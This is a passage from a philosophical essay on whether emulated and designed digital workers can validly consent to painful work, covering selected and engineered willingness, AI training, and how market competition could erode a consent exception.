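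People's considered choices can also differ from what they expect to make them happy. Econlib reports a survey that asked people whether they would rather be born in 1950 or 1990, and in which case they would be happier. Respondents overwhelmingly favoured 1990 on both questions. But among those whose answers differed, more chose 1990 while expecting to be happier in 1950 than the reverse. People can reasonably care about things other than happiness, such as freedom, so these choices weren't necessarily mistakes.

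Some philosophers think that a person's welfare consists in getting what she wants. On that view, a worker who wants a painful job for its own sake benefits from getting it. But she could still be suffering, and a ban on suffering is about how her experience feels. Her wanting the job may be a reason to let her have it, but it isn't evidence that the job is painless.

### Workers who would not otherwise exist

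An employer could argue that none of this matters, because he created the worker for the job. Without the job she wouldn't exist, so if her life is worth living at all, he hasn't harmed her. The lender in the previous section could make the same argument about a copy who starts out in debt.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published a human version of this case in 1982. As *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010) retells it, a couple who want a $50,000 yacht agree to create a child as a slave for an evil man, knowing they can't withdraw once they have signed. The master turns out to be fairly enlightened. The child has a life worth living, would insist on this if anybody asked, and doesn't wish he had never been born. The couple seem to have done something terrible, but it is hard to say how they made the child worse off, since he would otherwise not have existed.

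This is an example of the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes it as a conflict between intuitions. One is that giving someone an existence with unavoidable flaws isn't bad for them if the existence is still worth having. Another is that some acts of this kind are clearly wrong. The problem also affects large public choices. A serious effort to limit climate change would alter who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people living in the better climate would not have existed otherwise.

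One reply is that an act can be wrong even though it is bad for nobody, because it makes the world worse than it could have been. This reply works well against an employer who created an anxious worker but could have created a contented one. It works less well against Kavka's couple, whose alternative was to have no child. If total welfare is what matters, a slave whose life is worth living adds to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some impersonal theories of this kind also lead to the repugnant conclusion, that a big enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. On such a theory, Hanson's trillions of extra workers might be welcome, provided that their lives were worth living.

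The philosopher James Woodward argued that we can wrong people without leaving them worse off. In one example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The refusal saved his life, but the airline still violated his rights. Similarly, if digital workers have a right not to undergo severe suffering, an employer wrongs a worker by creating her for a job that will violate that right, even if she is glad to exist. As with Nozick's account of voluntary choice, someone would first have to establish that she has the right.

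Kavka's solution was to extend Kant's rule against using people merely as means so that it also covers creating them merely as means. Other philosophers, including Seana Shiffrin, say that causing someone pain or injury can harm them without making them worse off than they would have been. Their view explains why the slave child has a complaint, but it also implies that ordinary parents harm their children, since every life includes some pain. Some philosophers accept that the couple do not wrong the child, however bad their motives.

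The employer's defence has further weaknesses when the worker is software. It applies at most to the decision to create her. Once she is running, he could let her do painless work or spend 3 a period on pain relief, and she would be the same worker. If he refuses, he can't say she owes her existence to his refusal, unless he would never have created her on better terms. Even then, this only explains why he created her, and nobody has to keep to his original plans now.

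The defence is weakest when an employer starts a copy of a lawyer at noon, puts her through an afternoon of agony and deletes her in the evening. If the copy is a new person, the afternoon is her whole life, and it is hard to see how that life could be worth living. If she is the same person as the lawyer, she already existed and would have gone on existing without the job, so the agony makes her worse off. The employer would need a view of identity on which she owes him her existence and the lawyer's happy memories still count as part of her own life.

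The defence is more plausible for a copy that runs for years and mostly enjoys them, but it still requires that her life be worth living. Kavka's readers can accept this because he stipulates it, while an employer has to establish it. If the employer's main evidence is that the worker says so, and he created her from a line of workers selected for saying such things, he faces the same problem as with the 51%.

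### Evidence that could replace a yes

A better measure of a worker's welfare would be one that employers haven't used, directly or indirectly, to decide whom to copy. An inspector could offer pain relief during the job to a worker who has accepted painful work, with a guarantee that taking it won't affect her pay or her chance of further work. Selection for accepting jobs hasn't necessarily made her likely to refuse relief. If she takes it, the pain is probably bad for her. The test would become less reliable over time if relief reduced profits even slightly, because employers would then have a reason to copy workers who declined it.

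Asking workers about a job after they have done it reveals more about their welfare than asking them beforehand. A fresh copy may never have done the work, and if the employer always returns to the same saved state, no worker ever accepts on the basis of experience. Suppose 95 of 100 copies accept the job in the morning, but only 30 of those 95 say in the evening that they would do it again. The evening answers are the best evidence available, and an employer who deletes the copies before anyone can question them destroys that evidence.

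Another test is to ask whether a worker would rather have skipped the past hour, with the work finished and the pay unchanged. Wanting to skip it doesn't show that the hour was worse than nothing. Someone might happily skip a dull flight in the middle of a long life, but choose to experience it if they were going to die on landing. The evidence is much stronger if the worker would skip the hour even when it was the last she would ever have.

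Inspectors could also consult someone whom the market hasn't selected, such as a copy saved before employers began choosing accepters. She could read a detailed account of the work and say what she thinks of it without suffering it herself. But she might be wrong about the accepter, who may really enjoy things she would hate.

*Superintelligence 18* quotes Hanson advising people who dislike his scenario to study the new era in detail from the point of view of its typical residents, and to see what they enjoy and what fills them with pride. Such a study would be more useful than counting how many workers accept jobs, especially if it included behaviour that doesn't matter to employers. For example, if a worker spends her free hours avoiding every reminder of her job, that may be better evidence of how she feels about it than what she said at the interview.

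Inspectors could also check whether a cheerful emulated worker's brain shows the same patterns of activity as the brains of humans who report pain. This is promising because the emulation copies a human brain, and scientists can study human brains independently. But if the law relied on one particular pattern, employers would have a reason to choose workers who didn't show it, or to edit workers so that they didn't, whether or not this reduced their suffering.

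An AI system that was not copied from a person has no original whose pain could serve as a reference, and its maker may have trained it to describe its work cheerfully. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) warns that many moral intuitions and practices rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. One such assumption may be that someone who calmly says a job is fine probably isn't in agony. Inspectors could still offer such a system relief or a different task and see what it chose, but they would first need to find out whether its choices were related to how it felt.

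## Whether willingness that was selected or designed counts as consent

Suppose a digital lawyer has more than enough money to live on, isn't afraid of being shut down, and has read an honest account of a painful job. She wants the job and takes it. Her acceptance may be poor evidence that the job is good for her, but it can still count as consent, just as a boxer's permission counts even if boxing ruins his health.

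An objection to her consent therefore has to be about the desire itself. Perhaps an employer gains no permission from a desire he created in her, or perhaps that depends on how he created it.

### What a worker wants and how she came to want it

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), described two addicts who crave a drug and take it. One hates the craving and wishes he could resist it. The other is pleased to have it and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt thought that only the second addict takes the drug of his own free will, because only he acts on a desire that he wants to act on. On this view, which philosophers call a structural account, whether someone acts freely depends on how their desires fit together now, not on where those desires came from.

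Frankfurt's test sensibly implies that an employer shouldn't rely on the signature of a lawyer who keeps signing up for painful jobs and wishes she could stop. A worker who is glad to be willing passes the test, but so does a newly built mind whose engineer installed both the desire to take the jobs and the gladness about having that desire. Frankfurt accepted this kind of result. He later wrote that if a manipulator gave somebody a whole new character, that person would still be responsible for acting on it. The result is harder to accept when the question is consent, because an engineer who installed only the desire would have no permission to hurt the worker, but could get it by installing the gladness too.

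Other philosophers also think history matters. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) uses an example from Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student, and Beth is less industrious but thriving in her own way, until the dean hypnotises Beth and turns her into Ann's psychological twin. Frankfurt's test gives the same result for both, but it is natural to say that Beth, unlike Ann, no longer runs her own life.

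In 1991, John Christman proposed a test that explains the difference. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process that gave it to her, or wouldn't have resisted if she had noticed the process and thought about it clearly. Beth would presumably have resisted. The test is harder to apply to a mind designed from nothing, because nobody existed beforehand to resist. The finished mind can approve of how it was made, but it does so using values that its maker chose.

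Bales reports that Mele distinguishes influences that compel a desire from those that merely cause it. A maker compels a new mind to have a desire if the mind can't in practice get rid of the desire or weaken it. Humans may start life with a few desires like this, such as those for food and warmth. But they can drop many of their other desires, and they acquire new ones as they grow up.

By this standard, most emulated accepters would start out no worse than anyone else, since a bad enough experience could turn some of them into refusers. An employer who restarts a worker from the same saved state every morning prevents her from becoming one. This isn't compulsion in Mele's sense, since nothing is wrong with her psychology, but the result is the same.

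### Getting used to bad work

A worker can also come to want a painful job because she has had few alternatives. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that has shrunk to fit what is available without the person noticing. The title refers to the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with deliberate self-discipline, in which people train themselves to want less.

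Suppose the refuser, who took painful work only because she was 5 short each period, has now done it for two years. She says that ordinary contracts bore her, and she turns down a firm's offer of painless work at the same pay. She may have discovered that she prefers the painful work, or she may have stopped wanting painless work because she couldn't get it. In the second case, her employer can't use her present contentment to justify those two years, because they produced it.

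Selection can produce a willing workforce without changing what any worker wants. Elster's objection is to preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances, so it applies to workers who have got used to pain, but not to copies of someone who liked the work from the start.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), wrote about women in severe poverty who seem to accept deprivation, such as a mother who eats last and least. She objects to treating these women as unable to think for themselves, since many are making a sensible bargain with few options. She defines a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, formed in conditions that make flourishing difficult, and would probably change if the person thought it over in better conditions. She recommends that outsiders discuss such preferences with the people who have them and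 help improve their conditions, rather than overrule them.

An inspector could follow this advice with a digital worker by giving her a comfortable year and then asking her about the painful job again. If she changes her answer, her old conditions probably explain the old one. But if a maker has fixed her desire for the job so firmly that no comfortable year could change it, Khader's definition won't apply. Something may still be wrong, because Khader was writing about people who could still come to want something better, and a maker might remove that ability.

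### Servants who like serving

Most of the debate about designed workers concerns servants who are happy. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building them. He imagines a robot with human-level intelligence that wants to do laundry because it finds the look and smell of clean clothes as rewarding as humans find an orgasm. He argues that the robot isn't a slave, because nobody is making it work against its will. If it later reasoned its way out of wanting to do laundry, he says, forcing it to continue would be slavery.

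He puts a dilemma to followers of Kant, who hold that we must respect other beings' capacity to set their own goals. If the robot has that capacity, doing laundry is one of its goals, and we would wrong it by stopping it from doing laundry. If it lacks that capacity, he says, we can't wrong it by having it do laundry, any more than we can wrong a washing machine. He thinks a stronger objection is that the robot's life would be unfulfilling compared with a philosopher's. But the maker is adding a contented launderer to the world, not replacing a philosopher with one, and it is hard to say why that would be wrong.

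In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines the Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes any sort of person at the press of a button. One button makes an ordinary human. Others make somebody who dislikes tobacco and loves mathematics, somebody who enjoys nothing more than making people happy, and somebody devoted to particular people. If pressing the first button is permissible, Petersen can't find a point in the series where pressing a button becomes wrong.

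Petersen's most direct challenge to Christman and Mele uses a duplicate. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection might produce humans who are born with a strong desire to do science. They would presumably be as free as we are. The Person-o-Matic could make an exact duplicate of one of them today. If the duplicate isn't free, then freedom depends on how somebody came to exist, even when the result is the same down to the last molecule. Petersen finds that very hard to believe.

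Beth's case suggests the opposite, but Beth had earlier wanted something else, while the duplicate had no earlier self. Petersen agrees that it is plainly wrong to give an existing person servile desires against her will. He and the historical theorists therefore disagree mainly about minds that never wanted anything else. Emulations aren't such minds, because each begins as a copy of someone who already has wants. Petersen's defence might apply to an AI system built from scratch, but it doesn't justify an employer editing an emulated lawyer's desires.

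Petersen's defence of designed servitude also doesn't extend to work that hurts. He says he isn't defending servitude that is unpleasant for the servant, and his reasoning shows why he couldn't easily do so. He defends building a robot to look after sewage on the grounds that hydrogen sulphide isn't unpleasant in itself. Humans dislike the smell because of how they evolved, and a robot's maker could build it to feel differently. The same method applied to a painful job would produce a worker who didn't suffer, so a ban on suffering wouldn't apply to her. If the maker leaves the pain in and adds only a desire to do the job anyway, he hasn't removed what made the job objectionable.

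Petersen supports his view with the example of retrievers, which breeders have designed to love fetching. Nobody wrongs a retriever by throwing it a stick. But if a breeder produced one that was eager to fetch on a broken leg, the leg would still hurt, and we would think worse of the breeder for having made it eager.

### Complaints about the maker

Bales disagrees with Petersen even about contented servants. He makes the case as favorable to the maker as he can. The AI servants he imagines are roughly as sophisticated as humans, happy in their work, free to leave, and never asked to do anything immoral. They are servile from the first moment, so nobody has overwritten an earlier self, and they have no desires unrelated to their service. He still thinks that making them would impair their autonomy.

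1. Autonomy is a kind of self-government, and whether someone has it depends partly on her relations with other people and partly on how her desires arose.
2. She lacks full autonomy if her desires don't come about sufficiently independently of illegitimate influences, such as hypnosis.
3. An outside influence on her desires is illegitimate if it involves a lack of respect for her agency.
4. A maker shows that lack of respect by creating a mind whose desires all derive from what its masters desire.
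5. A willing servant is such a mind, so its maker impairs its autonomy.

Anyone who agrees with Frankfurt will reject the first premise. Bales supports the premise with Beth's case and with slavery, where it seems impossible to explain what the slave has lost without mentioning the slaveholder. But he says the premise is controversial and he is mostly assuming it.

Bales supports the fourth premise with Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and makes love whenever he is in the mood. She seems to lack self-respect because she gives her own agency no independent weight. Yet even she has some wishes that aren't about her husband, while the AI servant vacuums only because a human wants a clean room. He argues that someone who creates such a mind treats it as a tool and makes it unable to value itself properly.

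An emulated accepter doesn't fit this description well. She may have a spouse, tastes in music and a low opinion of her employer, and she may take painful work because she finds it absorbing, without caring whether her employer wants it done. But Bales also thinks a person's autonomy is impaired if she has her desires, whatever they are about, because they serve her creator's interests. That would apply to an accepter whose maker designed her to accept pain, however rich the rest of her life was.

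It still doesn't follow that a designed worker's consent is worthless. Bales asks whether we should create willing servants, and sets aside how we should treat them once they exist. Hill's deferential wife has impaired autonomy, but a dentist may fill her tooth if she agrees and may not if she refuses. To show that a designed worker's consent doesn't give an employer permission to hurt her, we need a reason to think that impaired autonomy matters more for consent to painful work than for consent to dental treatment.

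Bradley and Saad (2025) point out in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that doctors need much better evidence of informed consent before they take someone's kidney for a stranger than before they give a routine treatment that benefits the patient. Weaknesses in consent that we would otherwise overlook become important when an act would normally do serious harm and isn't mainly for the person's own good. Painful work for someone else's profit meets both conditions. Bales's conclusion against making willing servants would also be easier to defend if the servants suffered, because their joy is the best argument for making them.

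The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski argues that somebody who programs a person to serve shows manipulativeness, a vice in Aristotle's sense, even if the servant ends up with full autonomy. On this view the wrong lies in the maker's character and doesn't depend on the servant having lost anything, so it doesn't directly show that her consent is invalid. But a manipulator normally can't rely on the consent he obtains. If a salesman drugs a customer to make her like a car, he can't hold her to the purchase on the grounds that she likes it.

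Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, nevertheless opposes making it a crime to build servile minds, except perhaps extremely servile ones. In his analogy, a professor might steer a student into philosophy by giving her one-sided career advice, by slipping a mind-control pill into her water, or, if she is new and has no plans, by gradually instilling the values that will lead her to graduate school. Chomanski thinks the pill is by far the worst, because it overrides capacities she developed independently of the professor. Designing a new mind is more like influencing the student who has no plans, since there is nothing yet to override. He thinks that influence would also be wrong, but that the professor should not go to prison for it.

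Chomanski says that raising a child to be a concert pianist with few other options isn't a matter for the criminal law, but that raising someone to be an alcoholic might be. The pianist will probably have a satisfying career, or at worst a mediocre one. A mind designed to accept agony seems closer to the alcoholic. So somebody could agree with Chomanski about laundry robots and still want a law against making minds that will suffer willingly.

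In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if an AI deserves as much moral consideration as a human, its designers should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than the ones they might impose. Their example of what to avoid, which Bradley and Saad quote, is Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that wants to dive into the Sun to collect data. It believes it freely chose the mission, and it will feel immense pleasure as it dissolves.

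Sun Probe easily passes Frankfurt's test. Schwitzgebel and Garza object most strongly when the mission is trivial, because a being that gives up its life for so little doesn't value itself enough. Their reasoning also applies to pain. A worker with self-respect might volunteer for a day of agony to help test a painkiller that millions of people need, but she wouldn't endure it to save her employer the $3 that pain relief costs. If she never asks for the relief, or doesn't see why she should, something is wrong with how she values herself, even if she is sincere.

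Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humanlike*, says that artificial beings with humanlike moral standing should be both able and inclined to rebel if people mistreat them. Consent from such a worker would mean more, because the worker would be inclined to refuse mistreatment.

### Copying, choosing and editing

If designed willingness is objectionable because its maker is disrespectful or manipulative, the objection may not apply to willingness that spreads through selection. Bales says that only an agent can show a lack of respect, and a market is not an agent.

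A lawyer might have been an accepter long before anyone scanned her brain, running ultramarathons and taking cases that kept her awake for days. After the scan, she pays for copies from her own earnings, and they pay for more. Years later, most contract lawyers descend from her, though no investor selected her and nobody changed her attitude to pain. Each copy's desire goes back to an ordinary human childhood, so the copy passes both Christman's test and Frankfurt's.

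Each of these copies can probably consent, provided that someone asks her and tells her what the job involves. If the original's consent to a painful job would have counted, so does the copy's. Having a million copies of her affects other lawyers and changes what an inspector can infer from her acceptance, but it doesn't change her relationship with her employer.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say that an AI capable of informed consent shouldn't have to work without giving it. But they tentatively think that informed consent won't reliably protect AIs, even those as capable as an adult human. They particularly worry that consent could be engineered, and that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" to meet market demand for compliance.

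If somebody engineered a worker's consent, there is reason to doubt that it is real. The consent of a compliant worker who copies itself may be real, but it no longer protects anyone. Employers who offer humans dreadful terms usually have trouble finding takers, which limits how bad the terms can get. That limit disappears when an employer can use unlimited copies of one compliant worker. This may be a good reason to regulate the job, but it isn't a reason to deny that the worker consented.

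The case is less clear if an investor does the choosing. Suppose he interviews a thousand human volunteers, finds the one who minds pain least, and pays for a million copies of her. He is an agent, and the copies exist because their willingness suits him. On Bales's broader claim, it matters whether they also *have* their desires for that reason. In one sense they do, because he wouldn't have paid for copies with different desires. But the volunteer acquired those desires for reasons that had nothing to do with him, and he copied them without changing them. Armies recruit people who like danger, and we don't usually think this makes a soldier's decision to enlist any less her own.

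So the investor's copies can probably give permission too, as long as he only chooses among them. But he could also create the differences he selects for. Suppose none of the thousand volunteers is willing. He makes 5,000 copies of one of them, each with small random changes to its brain, and offers each copy the painful job. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of accepting, he has about a 99.3% chance of finding at least one who does (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). He keeps one who accepts and deletes the rest. He has then turned a refuser into an accepter, just as surely as if he had known which connection to alter. He might still call this selection, because he never decided which change to make and may not understand how it works.

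A process can count as design even if the maker used trial and error. It matters more whether he produced the willingness or found it. For example, if he made 5,000 variants of the first worker who accepted, kept the most eager one, and repeated this fifty times, the final worker might be willing to endure things that no human volunteer would.

Nearly everyone in this debate condemns an editor who directly alters someone who has refused a job. The editor does to her what the dean did to Beth, and the alteration resembles the professor's pill. Only she could have permitted the change, and its purpose was to make her willing to do the job she had refused. Frankfurt's account is the exception, since the altered lawyer may wholeheartedly endorse her new desire.

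The altered lawyer still presents a difficulty, because she wants the job, and ignoring what she says would mean siding with the version of her that refused, which is no longer running. If Beth now loves her research, the university should let her continue it, but it can still punish the dean, and her thanks would not excuse him. Similarly, the altered lawyer's agreement is a reason to treat her gently and not to change her back by force, but it doesn't give the editor permission to hurt her. There is also a remedy for the lawyer that Beth doesn't have. If a saved copy of the version that refused survives, someone can run it again.

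The refuser might agree to the edit. Petersen's condemnation doesn't cover that case, because he is concerned with changes against a person's will. If the edit would stop the work from hurting and she agrees freely, there seems to be little wrong with it. It would be something like taking a safe painkiller with permanent effects. If it would leave the pain and remove only her objection to it, she has much more reason to hesitate, because afterwards she won't want to leave even if the job gets worse. If she agrees only because she would otherwise run out of money, her consent to the edit has every problem that her consent to the painful job would have had, even though she won't feel any pressure after the edit.

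### Emma and trained AI systems

AI developers train a system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest until it behaves as they want. They rarely write a desire into it directly. Bradley and Saad examine how such training might affect a mind that matters morally. Their example is Emma, a fictional emulation that a company called OpenMind creates in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, though they don't offer her story as a forecast.

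Emma starts with settings averaged across all those brains, and at first she hardly has beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mind resembles that of a person who is dreaming or psychotic. After about another million years, she thinks coherently. OpenMind then places her in staged situations. When she makes a choice it doesn't like, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. When she has unwanted thoughts, it induces stress or fear until she stops having them. She ends up with deeply held values that feel authentic to her and a strong aversion to reflecting on them.

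OpenMind might make Emma happy to work for nothing and then ask for her consent. Bradley and Saad think her consent would not justify what the company does to her. It comes too late to cover the process that produced it. She also can't give informed consent while OpenMind is deceiving her about whether she is in a test. And since her psychology keeps changing, she may not still agree later.

The timing objection is weaker than it looks, because parents also have to shape a child's values before she can agree to it. But parents are supposed to do this for the child's sake, and OpenMind isn't trying to benefit Emma. The company could, in principle, end its deception before asking for her consent. Emma's aversion to reflecting on her own values is a stronger reason to doubt that consent. Petersen thinks that a person must be able to examine her desires and reject them, and Frankfurt's account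 also depends on a person taking a view of her own desires. If OpenMind has made Emma avoid this kind of reflection, it can't easily claim that she endorses what she wants. Her consent would then be doubtful even on an account that ignores how she came to have her desires.

Emma has human brain structures, and current AI systems don't. It is unclear whether training one of these systems is more like designing a mind from scratch or hypnotising Beth. If a system has no wants until late in training, shaping it before then overrides nobody's wants. If it already has wants and the developer trains it out of objecting to certain tasks, the case is much closer to Beth's. Bales notes in a footnote that changing an AI's desires during training might amount to brainwashing, but sets the problem aside. A developer who wanted to avoid brainwashing a system would need to know when its wants begin, which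 nobody can currently tell.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the AI company Anthropic compares Claude to an employee but says that Claude doesn't consent as a human does, can't quit as a human can, and isn't paid. Anthropic says this could raise serious ethical concerns if Claude matters morally. It also says it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement of the constitution as strong evidence that the document is right, because Claude was trained on it.

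Anthropic is discussing ordinary work, and doesn't claim to know whether Claude can suffer. Its remark about endorsement concerns evidence, but a similar point applies to permission. If a developer trains a system to approve of its conditions, the developer can't rely on the system's agreement as independent. Anthropic has given some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, which is at least a limited way of refusing. That ability would be stronger evidence about consent if Anthropic could show that training hadn't also determined when the models would use it.

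### Desires that nobody chose

A developer might reply that if consent counted only when a person's wants had no outside cause, no human would ever have consented to anything. Human desires come from evolution, which doesn't select for happiness, and from parents, schools and advertisers. Evolution made many people want children enough to go through childbirth, and midwives don't question a woman's consent because she didn't choose that desire.

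This is a good objection to the idea that an outside cause alone invalidates consent, but few of the critics hold that view. Bales doubts that his own autonomy would be impaired if a god had designed him. He suspects that a maker can preserve a created being's autonomy by choosing its goals with its flourishing in mind and leaving it plenty of freedom in how to pursue them. Petersen is right that a desire isn't fake merely because an intelligent being put it there. A designed worker's desires may really be her own, but her employer may still be unable to use them against her.

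Upbringing is a closer comparison than evolution, because parents shape a child on purpose. Suppose a father raises his daughter to welcome beatings, and when she is grown up he beats her, with her enthusiastic agreement. Hardly anybody would accept her agreement as a defence, because the father created her willingness and is now using it to excuse the harm he created it for. The problem isn't simply that her desires have causes, since everybody's do.

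The same objection applies to someone who edits a mind to make it willing, an investor who breeds willing variants, and a developer who trains a mind to accept tasks that hurt it. It doesn't apply to a lawyer who was always willing and paid for her own copies, or to an investor who merely found her. A firm that hires an edited worker from someone else didn't create her willingness, but if it knows how she became willing, it is in much the same position as a shop that knowingly buys stolen goods.

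Permission depends on what has happened between two people as well as on what one of them feels. Two lawyers could therefore want the same painful job equally, for what feel to them like the same reasons, and only one of them could give her employer permission. This may seem strange, but the surgeon who poisoned his patient also lacks permission to operate, even though he gets the same signature as an honest surgeon and his patient may be equally eager for the operation.

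The lawyers may not know which of them were altered. If the editor was careful, an altered lawyer will remember always having enjoyed painful jobs, and will be offended when an inspector suggests otherwise. Asking her more questions won't help much. The inspector would need the records of how she was made, and the employer would usually hold those.

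## How competition could erode a consent exception

Suppose inspectors could get those records and used them well. They would reject the consent of edited workers and of anyone whose employer had set out to make her desperate. Every lawyer still doing painful work would want to do it and would have validly consented, and the law would leave everyone else free to refuse. Refusing might still become unaffordable, because lawyers who refuse have to compete for rented hardware and customers with lawyers who accept.

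### Where the extra 12 goes

Suppose there are a million machines and no more can be added soon. At first the government bans suffering without exception, so every digital lawyer does painless work, which sells for 100 a period. Since lawyers and their lenders can always make another copy of a lawyer, they bid for machines until the rent, including power and upkeep, is also 100. Then the government adds an exception for workers who consent. A lawyer who accepts painful work drafts 12% more contracts on the same machine and earns 112 if the price of a contract stays the same.

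While the first accepters occupy only a few machines, the rent stays near 100, because the other bidders can't pay more, and each accepter keeps about 12. But accepters can spend that 12 on running more copies, which raises the rent. If every lawyer spends all her earnings on running copies, as in the 82-round calculation, the rent equals the average earnings of all lawyers. It is 100.12 when 1% of lawyers accept, 106 when half do, and 111.88 when 99% do. Lenders could speed up the rise by financing accepters' copies straight away. Once accepters can fill all the machines, the rent is 112, and a refuser who earns 100 falls 12 short of it every period.

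By then the accepters have gained nothing either. Their earnings and payments have both risen from 100 to 112, and they now suffer. The owners of the machines collect an extra 12 million a period.

If factories can supply any number of machines at a constant cost of 100, customers get the gain instead. The rent can't rise, so accepters compete by charging less. An accepter covers her costs as long as her larger output sells for 100, so the price of a contract can fall by about 11% (1 − 100/112). At that price, the refuser's work brings in about 89, but her machine still costs 100. The lawyers who suffer to produce the cheaper contracts again end up with nothing extra.

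Machine owners and customers would probably share the gain from the extra output, in proportions that depend on how easily factories can add machines. If the rent rose to 106, for example, accepters would break even once contract prices had fallen by about 5%, and a refuser would earn about 95. However they split it, competition leaves the refuser able to cover only about 89% of her running costs, because she drafts 100 contracts on a machine where an accepter could draft 112.

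Hanson expects a similar division of gains across an emulation economy, with wages falling while total wealth rises. People who own diverse assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, could get richer without working, so the owners who collect the extra 12 might include retired teachers. He also thinks it isn't bad, from the point of view of emulations who copy themselves many times, that each copy is poorer, since they evidently preferred many poorer copies to one richer one. That argument is reasonable for people who chose to make copies, but it doesn't apply to a refuser who never copied herself and whose rent went up because other people copied themselves.

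### Why a human refuser would still be there

A human lawyer in a similar market would earn less but could keep refusing painful work. Suppose she earns 100 and needs 30 to live on. Even if painful work became so common that contract prices fell by 11%, she would have 59 left over instead of 70. Prices probably wouldn't fall that far, because lawyers who accept painful work can't copy themselves. If only one human lawyer in a hundred accepts it, clients still need the other 99.

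People driven out of expensive cities by high rents usually go on living somewhere else. A digital worker who refuses to suffer can move to a cheaper data centre only if workers who accept suffering haven't already bid up the rent there. Even if it runs more slowly, it still can't earn enough to cover its rent.

Economists usually distinguish losses that come through prices from other kinds of harm. If a better lawyer takes my clients, I lose but the clients gain, and hardly anyone thinks the government should stop her. A machine owner could make the same argument about a worker who refuses to suffer, since somebody else gains from that worker's loss.

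However, the gain can be smaller than the suffering that produces it. Suppose there are 1,000 machines and 1,000 lawyers, and painful work pays 12 extra a period. Of the lawyers, 400 would pay 5 to avoid a period of this pain, and the other 600 would pay 20. At a rent of 100, only the 400 accept the work. But their growing numbers of copies bid the rent up towards 112, and the other 600 then accept too, because they would rather suffer than stop. If all 1,000 originals keep their machines, the owners gain 12,000 a period, while the lawyers bear pain that they would have paid 14,000 to avoid.

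All 1,000 workers preferred accepting to their alternatives when the firm asked, but only 400 had an acceptable alternative. By Olsaretti's definition, the other 600 didn't consent voluntarily. A consent exception can therefore lead to forced choices even if the first workers to consent chose freely.

### Mill's ten-hour day

John Stuart Mill described a similar trap for factory workers in 1848. He supposed that they all worked ten hours a day and would be better off if they all worked nine, for the same or nearly the same pay. But anyone who left an hour early while the others stayed would lose her job or a tenth of her wages. An agreement to stop after nine hours probably wouldn't last either, because if nearly everyone kept to it, someone who worked ten would earn an extra hour's pay at the higher hourly rate the agreement had brought about.

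Mill thought it wouldn't matter if only a few keen people worked the extra hour. But he expected so many to do it that "what some did from choice, others would soon be obliged to do from necessity", and they would all end up back at ten hours for the old wage. Workers might therefore need a law to get something they all wanted. Mill added that he wasn't recommending such a law at the time, and that whether wages would hold up was a question of fact.

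If the government withdrew the exception, the lawyers would still break even, without the pain. If machines were scarce at the time, lawyers would earn 12 less and pay 12 less in rent. If machines were plentiful, the price of contracts would go back up. This assumes the law covers the whole market. If lawyers abroad could still do painful work, their cheaper contracts would undercut anyone who obeyed a local ban.

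Mill's assumption that the workers all want the same thing is harder to satisfy. An accepter who finds painful work absorbing may not want a law against it, and a recent copy may exist only because the exception made her profitable. Mill would have been happy to leave a few such people alone. That policy is sensible for human workers because the keen ones remain few, but a single keen digital lawyer can be copied until her copies make up most of the profession.

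### Contracts that are harmless one at a time

Many economists think governments shouldn't stop a contract between willing adults if it harms nobody else. In *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, the economist Kaushik Basu (2007) calls this the principle of free contract. He thinks it is a good default that governments shouldn't override just because a contract seems distasteful. But he argues that it can fail even by the standard people usually use to defend it, which is that a change is good if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

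His main argument uses a game in which infinitely many people each decide whether to sign a contract, such as one for a job where they accept sexual harassment. Everyone receives a high payoff, say 10, if only a finite number of people sign, and a lower one, say 4, if infinitely many do. Half the people also get an extra payoff, say 3, from signing.

One person's signature never affects anybody else, because adding or removing one signer can't change whether the number of signers is finite or infinite. So everyone who likes the contract signs it and ends up with 7, while those who refuse get 4. If the government had banned the contract, everyone would have 10. Under the ban, granting one willing person's request for an exception would raise her payoff to 13 and harm nobody, but granting every such request would make everybody worse off.

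Basu also gives a version with only three people, which relies on differences too small to notice. Someone may not taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but a hundred extra grains are obvious. Similarly, each contract might make working conditions imperceptibly worse for everyone else. Each person signs because she prefers to, and the other two notice no change. But after all three have signed, they would all rather be back where they started.

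Basu has to assume infinity or imperceptible differences because he wants each contract to be completely harmless to others. The hardware market argument requires neither assumption, since each harm only has to be tiny. With a million machines, one more accepter raises everyone's rent by 0.000012 a period. No judge would forbid a lawyer to take a job she loves because of so small an increase, even though a million such jobs raise the rent by 12.

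The lawyers' case supports a ban less strongly than Basu's game does in one respect. The ban makes everyone in his game better off, but here it costs machine owners or customers money. Anyone who would support a ban only if nobody lost by it would therefore need a way to compensate them. Hanson prefers taxing emulations to forbidding them for a related reason: the extra wealth could in principle leave almost everyone better off. But he admits that political systems often fail to arrange such deals.

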